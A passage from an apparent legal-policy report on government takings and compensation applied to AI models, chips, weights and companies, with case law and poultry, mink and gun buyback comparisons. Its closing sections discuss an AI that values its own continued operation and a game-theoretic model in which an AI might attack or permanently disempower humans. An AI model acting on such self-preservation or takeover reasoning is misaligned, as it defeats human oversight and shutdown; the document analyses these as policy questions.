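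Others object to protecting the humans behind the AI. Jenkins (2026), writing about Delaware's plan on TheCorporateCounsel.net, asks why anyone would want to shield "the owners of Skynet" (the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films) from liability. The draft bill would make the member liable for using an AIC to commit fraud or wilfully break the law, and would require the member to keep enough capital in the company. But that capital might cover only a small part of the damage from a catastrophe.

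Another worry is that if a court accepted an AI as an owner, it might find it harder to refuse later claims, perhaps that switching the AI off requires a hearing for the AI itself. Corporations, for example, began with limited legal powers and now have constitutional rights to free speech and due process.

A legislature can grant one right without granting the rest. The Delaware draft treats an AI agent as a "person" only when referring to the manager of an AIC, and defines an "individual" as a living human being. Courts have accepted that kind of limited status in principle. In *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), a lawyer sued over Navy sonar on behalf of the world's whales and dolphins. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the case because no statute allowed animals to sue, but said that the Constitution's rules on who can bring a case did not prevent Congress from passing one.

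Congress could therefore let a trustee claim compensation for an AI's seized earnings without taking a position on whether the AI is conscious or has other rights. It could exclude money connected to a crime and require the trustee to keep any payment out of the AI's reach while a shutdown order was in force. These rules would address the worry about personhood fairly well, and much of the worry about funding a dangerous system.

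Congress would do better to set these conditions early, as with a ban on dangerous models. If it first let AIs own money outright and added the conditions later, an AI's trustee could argue that the new conditions took property the AI already had.

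## How much would a government have to pay?

If the US government takes an AI system, it normally owes the owner the system's fair market value on the day of the taking. That can be far less than the system is worth to the government, and less than the owner feels they have lost. Judges can price computer chips fairly easily, because people buy and sell them every day. Model weights are much harder to price, because companies rarely sell them and a buyer's offer would depend on whether the model was about to be banned.

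### What the owner lost

The city of Boston laid out a public street over 2,955 square feet of land owned by the local Chamber of Commerce. A neighbouring wharf company already had the right to cross this land and to keep it open to light and air, so the Chamber could do very little with it. The land would have been worth $60,000 without those rights, but with them in place the Chamber's loss was about $5,000. The Chamber, the wharf company and a bank with a mortgage on the land claimed the full $60,000, because together they held every right in it.

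In *Boston Chamber of Commerce v. City of Boston* (1910), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed only $5,000 for land the city took for a public street. A wharf company had a right of way over the land, but it lost nothing because it could still use the route as a street. Justice Holmes wrote that the Constitution "deals with persons, not with tracts of land", and that the question is "what has the owner lost, not what has the taker gained."

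This rule would limit the price of a model that is unusually valuable to the state. If commercial buyers would pay $5 billion for it and the army thinks it is worth $50 billion, the company gets $5 billion. But the rule also protects owners whose property is worth more to other buyers than to the government. An army that wants land for a firing range has to pay more for good farmland than for a swamp, even if either would do.

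The U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule strictly in *Brown v. Legal Foundation of Washington* (2003). Washington State required lawyers and some property agents to pool client deposits that were too small, or held too briefly, to earn the client any interest after costs. The pool's interest paid for legal help for the poor. Allen Brown's payment of $90,521.29 for a property spent two days in the pool and earned about $4.96. The Court assumed that the state had taken this interest from him but awarded him nothing, by five votes to four, because his money would have earned him no interest after costs without the pool.

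Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought the state owed the market value of what it took, which is easy to work out for a sum of money. He objected to basing compensation on what would have happened without the state's programme. *Valuing Interest* (Serkin, 2004) also treats the majority's "net harm" test as a departure from the usual standard of fair market value.

The disagreement could matter a great deal if the government copied a company's weights. Suppose the army runs the copy only on its own secret network, and the company had always refused to sell to the military. The company hasn't lost any sales, so its net loss might be close to zero under the majority's approach, while under Scalia's it could claim the market price of a licence. Oddly, a company that had been willing to sell to the army would have a better claim under the majority's approach, because it would have lost a paying customer.

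### Prices that the government pushed up

In March 1942, Cors bought a worn-out Coast Guard tug, built in 1895, for $2,875. He spent another $5,699.78 on repairs and did some of the work himself. That October, the government requisitioned the tug to heat fuel oil for warships. New York harbour was by then busy and short of tugs, and the Court of Claims valued his at $15,500. It attributed $5,000 of this to wartime traffic and the government's need for vessels.

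In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that the government need not pay for an increase in a vessel's price caused by its own special demand. Justice Douglas called that increase "a hold-up value, not a fair market value." He excluded only the effect of the government's demand in the particular market for such vessels, and said that the owner, Cors, was entitled to any value his repairs had added. The Court of Claims had not separated these causes, so the Supreme Court sent the case back.

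AI chips would raise the same difficulty. The price of a chip might rise from $30,000 to $45,000 in six months because the military and AI companies were both buying all they could find. A government that then requisitioned chips would probably owe something between the two prices, and experts would have to argue about how much of the rise each group of buyers had caused.

Price controls would make compensation simpler to calculate, but not more generous. Justia describes wartime cases in which owners of cured pork and black pepper could recover only the legal maximum price, even though the pork would have cost more than that to replace.

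### Taking a business for a while

When a government takes property for a limited time, it normally owes rent. The Army used the Kimball company's laundry for soldiers' washing from November 1942 to March 1946, and a jury set the rent at $70,000 a year and added $45,776.03 for damage beyond ordinary wear. The company wanted the fall in the plant's market value instead. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court preferred rent because, under the company's measure, an owner could get nothing if the building lost no value while the government occupied it.

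If a government took a new AI model for its best year, a fair rent could come close to the model's full price. The model could be obsolete by the time the company got it back, and anyone leasing it out for that year would charge for the lost value. The laundry's rent similarly included an allowance for normal depreciation.

Compensating the laundry for its lost customers was a harder problem. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the government had to pay what a buyer would have given for the temporary use of the laundry's customer relationships. It sent the case back to determine whether those relationships had been worth anything.

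Justice Frankfurter's reasoning depended on the seizure being temporary. If the government buys a laundry building outright, the owner can usually move the business and keep its customers, so the government doesn't pay for the customers. An owner who expects to get the building back can't sensibly open a second laundry and has to wait, so the government must compensate the owner for lost customers. It also has to pay for customers if it takes over a business to keep running it, as when a city takes over a water company. Justice Douglas dissented, arguing that the Army had never used the laundry's customer relationships and would have owed nothing for them if it had kept the plant permanently.

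An AI company could be in the laundry's position if the Army took its only data centre for a year and it couldn't rent enough computing capacity elsewhere. Its customers would move to a rival, and the company would have a good claim to compensation for losing them if it could prove what they were worth. It would probably have no such claim if officials permanently took one model but left the company free to serve the same customers with another.

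### What the price leaves out

Fair market value excludes any loss that wouldn't affect a buyer's offer. A family that has farmed the same land for a century would get no more for it than a speculator who bought it last year. Frankfurter explained that the government must pay only for value that one owner can transfer to another. He treated the loss of value that comes from an owner's special attachment to a property, or unique need for it, as "part of the burden of common citizenship."

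Owners usually can't recover their lawyers' fees, the cost of moving, or the harm to a business that has lost its premises. Some temporary takings are an exception. In *United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1945), the government condemned the temporary use of space that General Motors leased, and the company had less than two weeks to clear out its goods and dismantle its storage bins. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed the reasonable cost of moving to be included in the rent the government owed. A company could cite that case if it had to remove its chips from a rented data centre to make room for the Army's chips.

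Future profits count only to the extent that they raise the price a buyer would pay for the business. A court won't add up ten years of forecast earnings and award the total. Judges also exclude uses that are merely possible or imaginary. An AI company with signed contracts could therefore prove substantial value, while one that relied on what its next model might discover would have trouble unless it could show that buyers were already paying for that prospect.

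Compensation is usually based on market value rather than the cost of a replacement. Justia notes that the Supreme Court refused to award the cost of substitute facilities for a church's camp and a city's landfill because it could determine a market value for each. If a model cost $2 billion to train but rivals have since released better ones, its owner might receive only a small part of that sum.

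### How would a court price weights and secrets?

Frankfurter accepted that some kinds of property change hands too rarely to have a market price. For such property, a court can consider other evidence, including what the property is worth to its owner, as a guide to what someone else in the same position would pay. To value the laundry's customer base, he suggested looking at whether past earnings were unusually high for the size of the plant and how much the company had spent to win new business.

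A court could treat model weights similarly. It could estimate what the model earns beyond a normal return on the chips that run it, and how long this advantage would last. It could also look at licence fees and any offers from rivals. The main danger is that it would credit the weights with value that comes from the company's staff. Frankfurter made a related point about good management, whose benefits continue for a while under a new owner but fade unless that owner puts in similar skill and effort. Someone who bought the weights without the engineers would own a model that competitors might soon overtake.

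The natural measure of compensation for a trade secret is its value before the government's act minus its value afterward. The owner of a training method may lose nearly all of its value if officials publish it, but the loss may be too small to measure if they keep it in a locked file.

The company also has to prove that its trade secret had any value. Courts assume that land is worth something, but for intangible property *Kimball Laundry* requires "solid evidence" of what a buyer would pay. A company that describes its secrets as vaguely as xAI did in its suit against California would find this very hard to provide.

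An owner could use the government's own tax valuation to argue for more compensation. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Pung v. Isabella County* (2026), the county had assessed a family's house at $194,400 for tax purposes and then sold it for $76,008 to collect a debt of $2,241.93. Justice Thomas argued in a separate opinion that the county could not use one value when it taxed the family and a lower one when it had to pay them. The majority accepted the auction price partly because owners can usually avoid a tax sale by borrowing money or selling the house themselves. An AI company could not avoid condemnation in these ways. If the government had taxed the company on the basis that its model was worth $10 billion, it would have trouble arguing in court that the model was nearly worthless.

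### Banning a model before seizing it

Courts value property at its most profitable legal use. If the law has recently banned running a model, a court will normally ignore what the company could have earned by running it, unless there is a reasonable chance that the ban will be lifted. The model might still be worth something to researchers or foreign buyers, if the ban allows such sales. A government could save a lot of money by banning a model first and seizing it later.

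Landowners near the Everglades in Florida accused the federal government of this kind of tactic, arguing that federal officials had influenced a county rule to make the land cheaper. The rule, which Dade County adopted in 1981, limited new building in the area to one home per 40 acres. Congress extended the national park over the land in 1989, and the government began filing condemnation cases there in 2000.

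In *United States v. 480.00 Acres of Land* (2009), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that judges may ignore such a restriction only if the owner shows that its primary purpose was to lower the land's value, or that the authorities adopted it with the specific intent of making a later condemnation cheaper. The owners could not show either, and received $700 to $900 an acre instead of the $1,500 to $2,000 they had asked for.

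The judges admitted that this test gives governments a reason to hide their real motives. They still thought bad faith should be the exception, and that the government, like other landowners, should be able to take part in local planning decisions. An AI company would rarely win under this test, because officials who ban a model would nearly always have a safety reason on record.

#### A worked example: is the system worth 40 or 100?

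The calculation is less obvious when a ban is only likely. With hypothetical numbers, an AI system is worth 100 to anyone allowed to run it and nothing to anyone else. When the government seizes it, there is a 60% chance that a lawful safety ban was coming anyway, and the owner would have received no compensation for that ban.

If the risk of a ban counts, the system is worth 40:

0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40

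A buyer who knew about the risk would have offered about 40, or a little less if cautious. Paying the company 100 would leave it better off than if the government had never interfered with the system.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961) supports this kind of discount. A power company owned an unused right to flood 1,540 acres. The federal government then took the land's flooding rights for its own dam. A lower court awarded the company $65,520, as if it had been certain to flood the land. The Supreme Court ordered a new calculation that accounted for the chance that the company would never have used its right.

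The same case also supports an award of 100. The Court added that judges estimating this chance should give no weight to the prospect that the government would take the property. If officials planned the ban and the seizure together, a buyer's fear of the ban was really a fear of the seizure. Counting that fear would let the government reduce the award by convincing buyers that a ban was likely. It would owe 10 if everyone believed a ban was 90% likely, and 1 if they believed it was 99% likely.

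The right figure therefore depends on why a ban was 60% likely. If Congress was considering a ban for its own reasons, and the Army seized the system to use it, 40 is the better answer. If one agency planned a ban mainly to make the seizure cheaper, the company should get 100. If both played a part, with an unrelated bill adding 20 percentage points and the agency's attempt to lower the price adding the other 40, ignoring the agency's part leaves a 20% chance of a ban and a value of 80.

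The hardest case is when an agency sincerely wants to ban the system for safety reasons and also plans to seize it. The company would cite *Virginia Electric* and argue that the ban and the seizure were part of one project. The government would cite the Everglades case and argue that a real safety measure lowers the owner's compensation no matter who adopts it. The government has the better argument if it would have banned the system even without a plan to seize it, because the company would then have lost the right to run it anyway.

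The figure of 40 also holds only if the ban itself would not have been a taking. If a court would certainly have awarded the company 100 for the ban, a buyer would have had no reason to fear it, and the system would have been worth 100. If the chance of such an award was one in two, a buyer would have valued the system at 70, which is 40 for the chance of no ban plus 30 for the chance of a ban with compensation.

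Later events shouldn't change the amount, because courts value property at the date of the taking. If the legislature abandons the ban a month later, the company still gets 40. Under a literal reading of *Brown*, judges might instead ask what the owner would actually have had without the seizure, and award 100 if the ban failed and nothing if it passed.

### Taking control without paying for the company

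A government that mainly wants to control an AI company may not need to buy all of it. In Porcaro's example of a company worth $200 million, taking 51% of the stock would cost $102 million. The government could then replace the board and the executives. The remaining shareholders might sue, claiming the government had effectively taken their shares too. Porcaro thinks they would have a stronger case if the government closed the company than if it kept running it much as before.

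Control of Anthropic might cost even less relative to the company's value. Porcaro, writing before the company went public, describes two special shares. A trust holds the Class T share, which lets it appoint a majority of the board. An entity called the Founder LLC holds the Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes. Neither share has any claim to the company's economic value. A government that seized only these two shares would control the company and leave nearly all of its economic value with the other shareholders.

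Porcaro thinks the price would be above zero, since control of Anthropic is worth something, but possibly far below the valuation the company was seeking. He thinks the other shareholders might have a surprisingly weak claim. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may pursue its stated purpose even when this doesn't maximise returns to shareholders. Anthropic also warns investors in its offering documents that the trust may act against their financial interests.

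He concedes that the plan could go wrong. Shareholders would sue, engineers might leave and the market would react. Judges might be sceptical of such a novel approach, and it is unclear what price they would set. Shareholders could also argue that a president needed approval from Congress.

*Boston Chamber of Commerce* supports Porcaro's argument because it requires the government to pay each owner for that owner's own interest, not to value divided property as if one person held it all. But the two shares might not be cheap, because some buyers might pay billions to choose Anthropic's directors, even without dividends. If the holders weren't free to sell the shares, there would be no market price, and a court might have to estimate one from what buyers pay for control of other companies.

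The other shareholders could cite *General Motors*. In that case, the Court objected to a government that chops an owner's property "into bits", takes only those it wants and leaves the owner with a remainder that may be useless. But General Motors had held both the part the government took and the part it left, whereas Anthropic's other shareholders never had control to lose. They would probably need to show that the government had used its control to destroy the value of their shares. If the government had to pay, Senator Sanders's proposal would save it much less, because the proposal would take half of each company's economic value along with the votes.

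### When the loss is the AI's own continued operation

Compensation works best when owners can use the money to replace what they lost, as when someone who loses a house buys another. Suppose a future law lets an AI own its savings and its weights, and the government takes the savings, deletes every copy of the weights and pays full market value for both. A trustee would receive the money, but the AI would not be running and could not spend it.

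A higher price for the weights would not solve this problem. A buyer might pay a great deal for them, but only because the model could do profitable work. That price doesn't measure how much the AI values its own continued operation, which it can't transfer to anyone else. Under *Kimball Laundry*, the government doesn't have to pay for an owner's unique need for its property, and *Brown* confirms that owners get nothing for losses that aren't financial.

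The Fifth Amendment mentions life separately from property, and the Takings Clause doesn't let a government take someone's life for public use, even if it pays market value. Compensation law provides no way to determine whether an AI has anything comparable to lose.

Money could still help some AIs. If an AI's main goal was to fund research into a disease, a trustee could spend the compensation on that research after officials had deleted the AI. But if its main goal was to keep running, no payment would make up for permanent deletion, and a sealed copy that someone might run again later would be worth more to it.

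## What happens when states pay for property they destroy for safety?

Legislatures often pay for dangerous property even where a constitution would probably let them destroy it without compensation. The United States pays poultry farmers when it orders them to kill flocks because of bird flu. Denmark paid its mink farmers after a nationwide cull, and Australia paid gun owners for their guns after a mass shooting. Most owners complied in all three countries, but it's hard to tell how much the money contributed.

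### Poultry flocks in the United States

Bird flu spreads quickly and kills most of the chickens it infects. When the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) orders a farmer to destroy a flock, it pays the birds' fair market value. This is generous, because most of the birds would soon have died. A court that valued them as it would a house about to burn might award almost nothing.

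Compensation gives farmers a reason to report early. APHIS pays for birds it orders destroyed, so a farmer who delays reporting while the virus spreads through a barn has fewer live birds to claim for.

When the US Department of Agriculture's animal health agency, APHIS, paid poultry farms for birds destroyed to stop avian flu, the farms had less reason to keep the virus out. The Federal Register's *Payment of Indemnity and Compensation for Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2024) describes how APHIS tried to fix this. In the 2014–15 outbreak, it at first paid in full whether or not a farm had a biosecurity plan, which covers precautions such as disinfecting equipment and keeping wild birds away from feed. From 2016, larger producers had to state that they had a plan and were following it. From 2018, state officials also had to audit the plans every two years. They did this by reviewing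 paperwork, and no plan failed.

Another outbreak began in 2022. By November 2024, APHIS had spent $1.25 billion on indemnity and compensation, including about $227 million for farms infected more than once. The virus had infected 67 commercial farms at least twice, and 19 of those at least three times. One producer had avoided the audits altogether, and six of its farms became infected. When APHIS announced new rules, it gave a higher figure for farms with repeat infections, more than $365 million out of nearly $1.1 billion. Those farms received about 18% or 33% of the money, depending on which figures are right.

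Under the new rules, which took effect on December 31, 2024, a farm that has had an infection must pass an audit before it restocks, or APHIS won't pay for the new birds if they become infected. An inspector normally visits the farm and looks for problems such as rodents and holes in the barn. Farms near an infected one must also pass an audit, usually by video, before bringing in birds. Smaller farms, such as those with fewer than 75,000 laying hens, are exempt.

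APHIS found that previously infected farms that had volunteered for audits had no new infections within 180 days of restocking. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because farmers who volunteer for an audit are probably more careful than other farmers.

### Denmark's mink

By November 2, 2020, the coronavirus had reached 191 of Denmark's roughly 1,100 mink farms, and scientists had found mutated strains that they feared might undermine vaccines. On November 4 the government announced that farmers would have to kill every mink in the country, including healthy ones, and offered a bonus to those who finished by November 19. The European Commission's *State Aid SA.61945 (2021/N)* (2021), which approved much of the later compensation, puts the number of animals at about 15.5 million.

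The Danish government had no legal authority for a nationwide mink cull. *Denmark's mink-cull law is dead* (Buttler, 2020) reports that farmers had killed at least 10 million mink by the time the government's attempt to rush a law through parliament failed. The government found a majority for a law on November 16, and the Act is dated December 29. The food minister resigned. Courthouse News reports that an official inquiry later concluded that ten senior officials could face punishment for not telling the prime minister that the government lacked the authority.

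Politicians agreed on compensation only in late January 2021, after most of the mink had been killed. The Local's *Denmark to spend billions on compensation deal for mink farmers* (2021) put the total at up to 18.8 billion kroner, or about €2.5 billion. Farmers were to get 10.9 to 11.9 billion kroner of this, according to extracts from the agreement published by the law firm DLA Piper. Most of the rest was for related businesses, such as feed suppliers, and for demolishing farm buildings.

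Farmers who left the industry could claim for their dead mink, their buildings and equipment, and the profits they would have made until 2030. Officials estimated those profits from average fur prices in 2010–2019, leaving out the best and worst years. This favoured the farmers because prices in 2019 were the lowest of the decade, although the authorities argued that fur prices had always gone up and down. Among other limits, farmers couldn't claim to produce skins worth more than 5% above the average, and farms that had stopped operating by June 2020 got nothing.

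Farmers who wanted to start again after the ban could claim for their dead mink and for necessary running costs, but not for general wages. Only 15 chose this option, according to Nature World News (2022), so Denmark had in effect bought out the industry. Its compensation was far more generous than the European Court of Human Rights had required in the British handgun case, where the Court didn't count future income as a possession.

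The money came slowly because valuers had to inspect each farm and its accounts. By mid-2022, more than 18 months after the cull, farmers had received just over 5 billion kroner, less than half of the agreed amount. The European Commission allowed payments to continue until April 2027.

The cull itself went fast, but that says little about whether the bonus worked. The farmers thought they were obeying a lawful order.

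### Australia's guns

In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Twelve days later, Australia's governments agreed to ban self-loading rifles, self-loading shotguns and pump-action shotguns, and to pay their owners. The constitution requires the federal parliament to provide "just terms" when it acquires property, but this doesn't bind the states, which regulate guns, so they could probably have banned the weapons without paying.

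Australia's gun buy-back scheme ran for a year in most states. The Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997) reports that owners surrendered about 640,000 guns and received about A$304 million. To pay for it, the federal government raised the Medicare levy, an income tax that helps fund health care, by 0.2 percentage points for one year. Someone with a taxable income of A$30,000 would have paid an extra A$60.

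Officials valued the guns at their March 1996 prices, before the massacre, so the ban couldn't push the price down. They used advertisements and dealers' prices to draw up a price list for about 340 new and used models, so most guns didn't need a separate valuation. Compensating dealers for lost business took much longer. Ministers agreed on a formula only in July 1997, and officials had processed hardly any of the 480 claims when the scheme ended that September.

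The offer also attracted weapons that nobody had planned to buy, including machine guns, grenade launchers and flamethrowers that were already illegal. A federal office told the states that it would reimburse them for illegal weapons too, although the law didn't allow this. One Tasmanian dealer received about A$2 million for five tonnes of machine-gun parts. The Northern Territory paid about A$20,000 each for aircraft cannon from the Second World War, while Queensland paid about A$2,500. Parliament had to amend the law to cover at least A$7.5 million of such payments. South Australia and Western Australia avoided the problem by paying only for newly banned guns.

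In a survey by the Sporting Shooters' Association of Australia (SSAA), about two-thirds of the shooters who gave an opinion were satisfied with what they received for their guns. But the association complains in *National Firearms Buyback* that buybacks leave owners to bear the cost of things like licence fees and gun safes they no longer need.

Nobody knows what share of the banned guns the scheme collected. Officials had estimated that there were 1.5 million but didn't trust the figure, and they never set a target. In a mid-1997 survey, a few months before the scheme ended, about 27% of people who had owned a banned gun still had one. New Zealand's auditor found the compensation in the country's 2019 buyback appropriate but also had too little data to measure compliance, according to 1News' *Gun buyback report finds effective managing by police* (2020).

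### Can full payment encourage waste and carelessness?

Economists have long worried that compensation distorts what owners do before a taking. *The Taking of Land* (Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro, 1984) showed that full payment can lead people to invest too much in property the government is likely to take.

Suppose a company can spend $60 million to train a model that will be worth $100 million if the government lets it run. There is a 50% chance that the government will destroy the model as soon as it is finished, whatever the company does. On average, society gets $50 million of value for $60 million of spending, so the model isn't worth training. A company that expects no compensation won't train it. A company that expects the full $100 million in compensation will, because it makes a $40 million profit whether or not the government destroys the model.

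In this simple case, paying nothing is efficient. But if owners can affect the government's decision, neither paying in full nor paying nothing is generally efficient. A company that expected no compensation might, for example, hurry to sign up hospitals and banks so that shutting down its model would be too disruptive.

Lee (2019), in *Uncompensated Takings*, accepts the logic but thinks the waste is negligible in practice. Few owners can tell a 15% risk of a taking from a 25% risk. People also build things because they want to use them, and an owner whose new office block is condemned has to spend another year building a replacement, usually without compensation for the lost profits. Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, goes further, with a model in which the compensation rule does not affect investment.

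Lee's points are convincing for office blocks but less so for safety precautions, because a farmer can skip disinfecting a truck without estimating any probabilities.

Suppose a $2 million security upgrade would reduce the chance that the government has to destroy a $100 million model from 10% to 5%. The upgrade is worth buying because it prevents an average loss of $5 million, but an owner who expects full compensation gains nothing from it and won't buy it. If the government pays only half of any loss, the upgrade saves the owner $2.5 million on average, slightly more than it costs. The government could instead pay in full, but only to owners who had bought the upgrade. This would give owners an even stronger reason to buy it and fully protect those who did. It is the better solution if officials can check who took the precautions, which APHIS couldn't do with paper audits.

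### What does it cost not to pay?

The classic economic argument for compensation comes from the law professor Frank Michelman, who introduced the idea of "demoralisation costs" in 1967. These include the distress of owners who lose property without payment and of others who realise they could be next, as well as the work and investment that people give up as a result. Michelman thought a government should pay compensation when these costs would exceed the "settlement costs", the time and money it takes to decide who should get how much.

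Fischel's view that the Virginia cedar owners' losses weren't worth valuing fits this test. The Australian buyback probably passes it. Setting up, promoting and running the scheme cost the states about A$57 million, or 19 cents for every dollar paid to gun owners. Without payment, hundreds of thousands of people would have lost property they had bought legally, and many would probably have hidden their guns. Demoralisation is hard to measure, though, so governments can easily exaggerate or ignore it.

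Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argues that the risk of a change in government policy is much like any other business risk. The state doesn't normally compensate companies ruined by competitors, and leaves them to buy insurance or diversify. Kaplow thinks that relying on the market is usually more efficient than government compensation for policy changes too. An insurer would charge more to cover a riskier model, so the developer would take the risk into account before training it. Kaplow later complained that people had often read his claims without their qualifications, and partly blamed his own "excessive exuberance or carelessness".

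The main objection is that this insurance may not exist. Vicki Baker's home insurance, for example, didn't cover the damage police did to her house. Masur and Nash (2010) conclude that private insurers can't price the risk of legal change well enough to offer adequate cover. Lee adds that an insurer might need to know what officials were discussing in private, and would have a strong incentive to lobby against takings. AI would be especially hard to insure because there are few leading developers, and one new law could shut down all their best models at once.

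### Do governments take more care when they have to pay?

Many economists and lawyers think that having to pay compensation restrains governments, because officials who can take property for free will ignore what it is worth to its owners and take too much. Levinson (2000), in *Making Government Pay*, replies that governments respond to political incentives, not market ones. Taxpayers pay the compensation, and officials care about it only if it loses them support. Paying owners can even make a bad project easier to carry out, because the people most likely to fight it then have less reason to.

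The Danish cull fits Levinson's view. Ministers ordered it months before anyone had agreed on the compensation, and one minister lost his job because the order was illegal, not because it was expensive. In Australia, the government told voters it would raise their taxes to pay for the guns and went ahead anyway.

Serkin (2006) argues that local governments are averse to risk, so the prospect of a large takings judgment may deter them from acting even when they should. He would reduce the compensation they have to pay. Another reason for paying compensation, according to Bell and Parchomovsky's *The Hidden Function of Takings Compensation* (2010), is that it limits how much politicians can profit from takings and so discourages corruption.

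Levinson is probably right about national emergencies. If so, compensation won't do much to stop a government from overreacting to an AI scare. But his argument also gives us less reason to worry that officials will fail to act because they fear having to pay, as in the story of the Lord Mayor and the forty houses. A national government that believed an AI system was about to cause a disaster probably wouldn't hesitate over a few billion dollars.

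### Owners who hid the danger or ignored precautions

A government can reduce or refuse payment if an owner made the danger worse. Belgium did this to the cattle company that failed to report aborted calves, and the American audit rules do something similar. But a penalty for carelessness can give owners a reason to hide the result.

Suppose an AI company skips the required security checks and then discovers that its model can help people make a virus. If it has already lost all right to compensation, it gains nothing financially by reporting the discovery. Under a better rule, the government would pay careless owners a reduced amount if they report promptly, and nothing if they conceal the danger. Under the American poultry rules, a farm that restocks without the required audit gets no payment if the new birds fall ill, even if the owner reports the illness promptly.

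Owners also need a way to challenge a refusal. A farmer who fails an audit has 14 days to ask for a review, and a panel of state and federal officials may make the final decision. An AI company could have billions of dollars at stake, so it might reasonably want a more independent reviewer.

### From farms and gun cabinets to AI developers

The lesson about precautions applies well to AI, because a developer can train another model after a deletion, just as a poultry farmer can restock after a cull. If the government pays for the first model without asking how it became dangerous, it may soon be paying for a second. Inspectors would also have to test the company's security themselves, because an AI company can write a convincing safety plan at least as easily as a farmer can.

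The poultry programme's evidence on reporting is less useful for AI. A barn full of dying chickens is hard to hide for long, whereas a developer may be the only one who knows about a dangerous ability that appeared in its own tests. Paying for prompt reports could therefore matter more for AI than for poultry, but we can't tell from the poultry programme how large the payments would have to be.

Destruction is also harder to verify for model weights than for rifles, because a company can hand over its weights, collect the money and keep a copy.

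Valuation would also be harder. Australia could look up the price of a used shotgun, and Denmark had ten years of fur auctions to draw on, but a new AI model has no comparable price records. Its owner can also afford better lawyers than a mink farmer can. A single claim for a model worth $10 billion would be roughly twice what the three programmes paid or promised.

Taxpayers may also have less sympathy for an AI company than for poultry farmers or gun owners. Wild birds brought the flu to many of the farms, and most gun owners had bought their weapons legally and never hurt anyone, whereas an AI developer built the dangerous system itself, often after warning the public about the risk. Michelman's argument still has some force, because investors who saw a careful company lose everything might stop funding useful models as well as dangerous ones, though less funding for the dangerous ones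 would do little harm.

Any payment scheme for AI would have to avoid Australia's mistake with the machine-gun parts. Developers save many intermediate versions of a model during training. If the government offered to pay for every dangerous set of weights, a company could claim payment for hundreds of old versions it had no plans to use.

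## Could a state keep the power to shut down an AI and still pay for what it takes?

A state could keep the power to shut down an AI and still pay for what it takes, because the power to stop an AI is separate from the right to keep the AI's money. Under eminent domain, a state can already take land but must compensate the owner. If a law let AIs own property, a similar rule would let officials halt a dangerous AI within minutes without adding its lawful earnings to the Treasury. Governments would then have no financial reason to shut down a rich AI. AIs might also be more willing to accept a shutdown, but that is less certain.

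### Why trade might prevent a fight

The main safety argument for protecting an AI's property comes from Salib and Goldstein, who treat humans and AIs as two players in a game. Each player can attack the other or leave it alone. An attack by humans includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking complete control of it. An attack by the AI is anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their own goals.

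| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The numbers are illustrative. If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by staying passive. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects humans to shut it down.

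One possible remedy is a bare right not to be switched off. Humans could still make the AI work for them but would have to treat it somewhat better. Salib and Goldstein assign payoffs of 1,500 to the AI and 3,500 to humans in this case. Both prefer this to their alternatives, since the AI would get 1,000 from a fight and humans would get 3,000 by leaving the AI alone.

Salib and Goldstein reject this remedy because it depends too much on the exact numbers. The AI needs more than 1,000 and humans need more than 3,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to share. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no version of the right could satisfy both sides. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, because everything the right gives the AI is taken from humans. Humans who expected the AI to grow stronger would be tempted to break the promise while they still could.

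Trade is different because both sides gain from it. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, for example. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, far less than the 5,000 either could get from a successful attack. But an attack ends the game, while trade can continue, and after 1,667 rounds each side has 5,001.

Contracts are of little use to an AI without property rights, because its developer or the government could take whatever it was paid. Salib and Goldstein would also let AIs sue people who damage them, since otherwise a customer could threaten to destroy an AI to get a better price. They quote a historian's account of Portugal, where the Inquisition took all the assets of the merchants it imprisoned. Creditors couldn't recover their loans, so foreign merchants became reluctant to do business even with Portuguese merchants who were still free. A government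 that confiscated everything an AI held could likewise leave its suppliers and lenders unpaid and make them reluctant to deal with other AIs.

#### How much weight can the model bear?

The figure of 1,667 rounds assumes that a payoff far in the future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would generally just mean more rounds, but that is true only if the future is nearly certain. If there is a 0.1% chance after each round that trade ends for good, the players can expect about 1,000 rounds, worth 3,000, and no number of possible rounds makes trade worth as much as a successful attack. Trade is worth more only if that chance is below 0.06%.

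A government's power to shut down an AI creates this kind of risk. If officials use that power often, or never let a halted AI resume, they weaken the AI's reason to prefer trade.

The model also requires humans to have something worth selling. Salib and Goldstein think this could last even if AIs become better than people at every task, because an AI short of chips might still hire humans to maintain its servers and save the chips for more valuable work. If AIs were short of energy instead, they would have less reason to keep humans around, because people need energy to survive.

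Even then, peace and conflict are both stable outcomes. Each side does best by trading if it expects the other to trade, but an AI that expects an attack still does better by fighting. Salib and Goldstein therefore want legislatures to grant these rights before AIs are dangerous, to show that humans intend to cooperate.

In one randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This supports the idea that trade reduces conflict between people, but those investors also had families, neighbours and a fear of dying in a war, and an AI might have none of these.

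#### Rights with conditions

Salib and Goldstein would make an AI's rights depend on duties, because an AI could use its earnings to make itself more capable until it no longer needed or feared humans. It might have to get human approval before improving its own abilities, avoid buying weapons or political influence, keep records of how it uses computing power, and give regulators copies of its weights.

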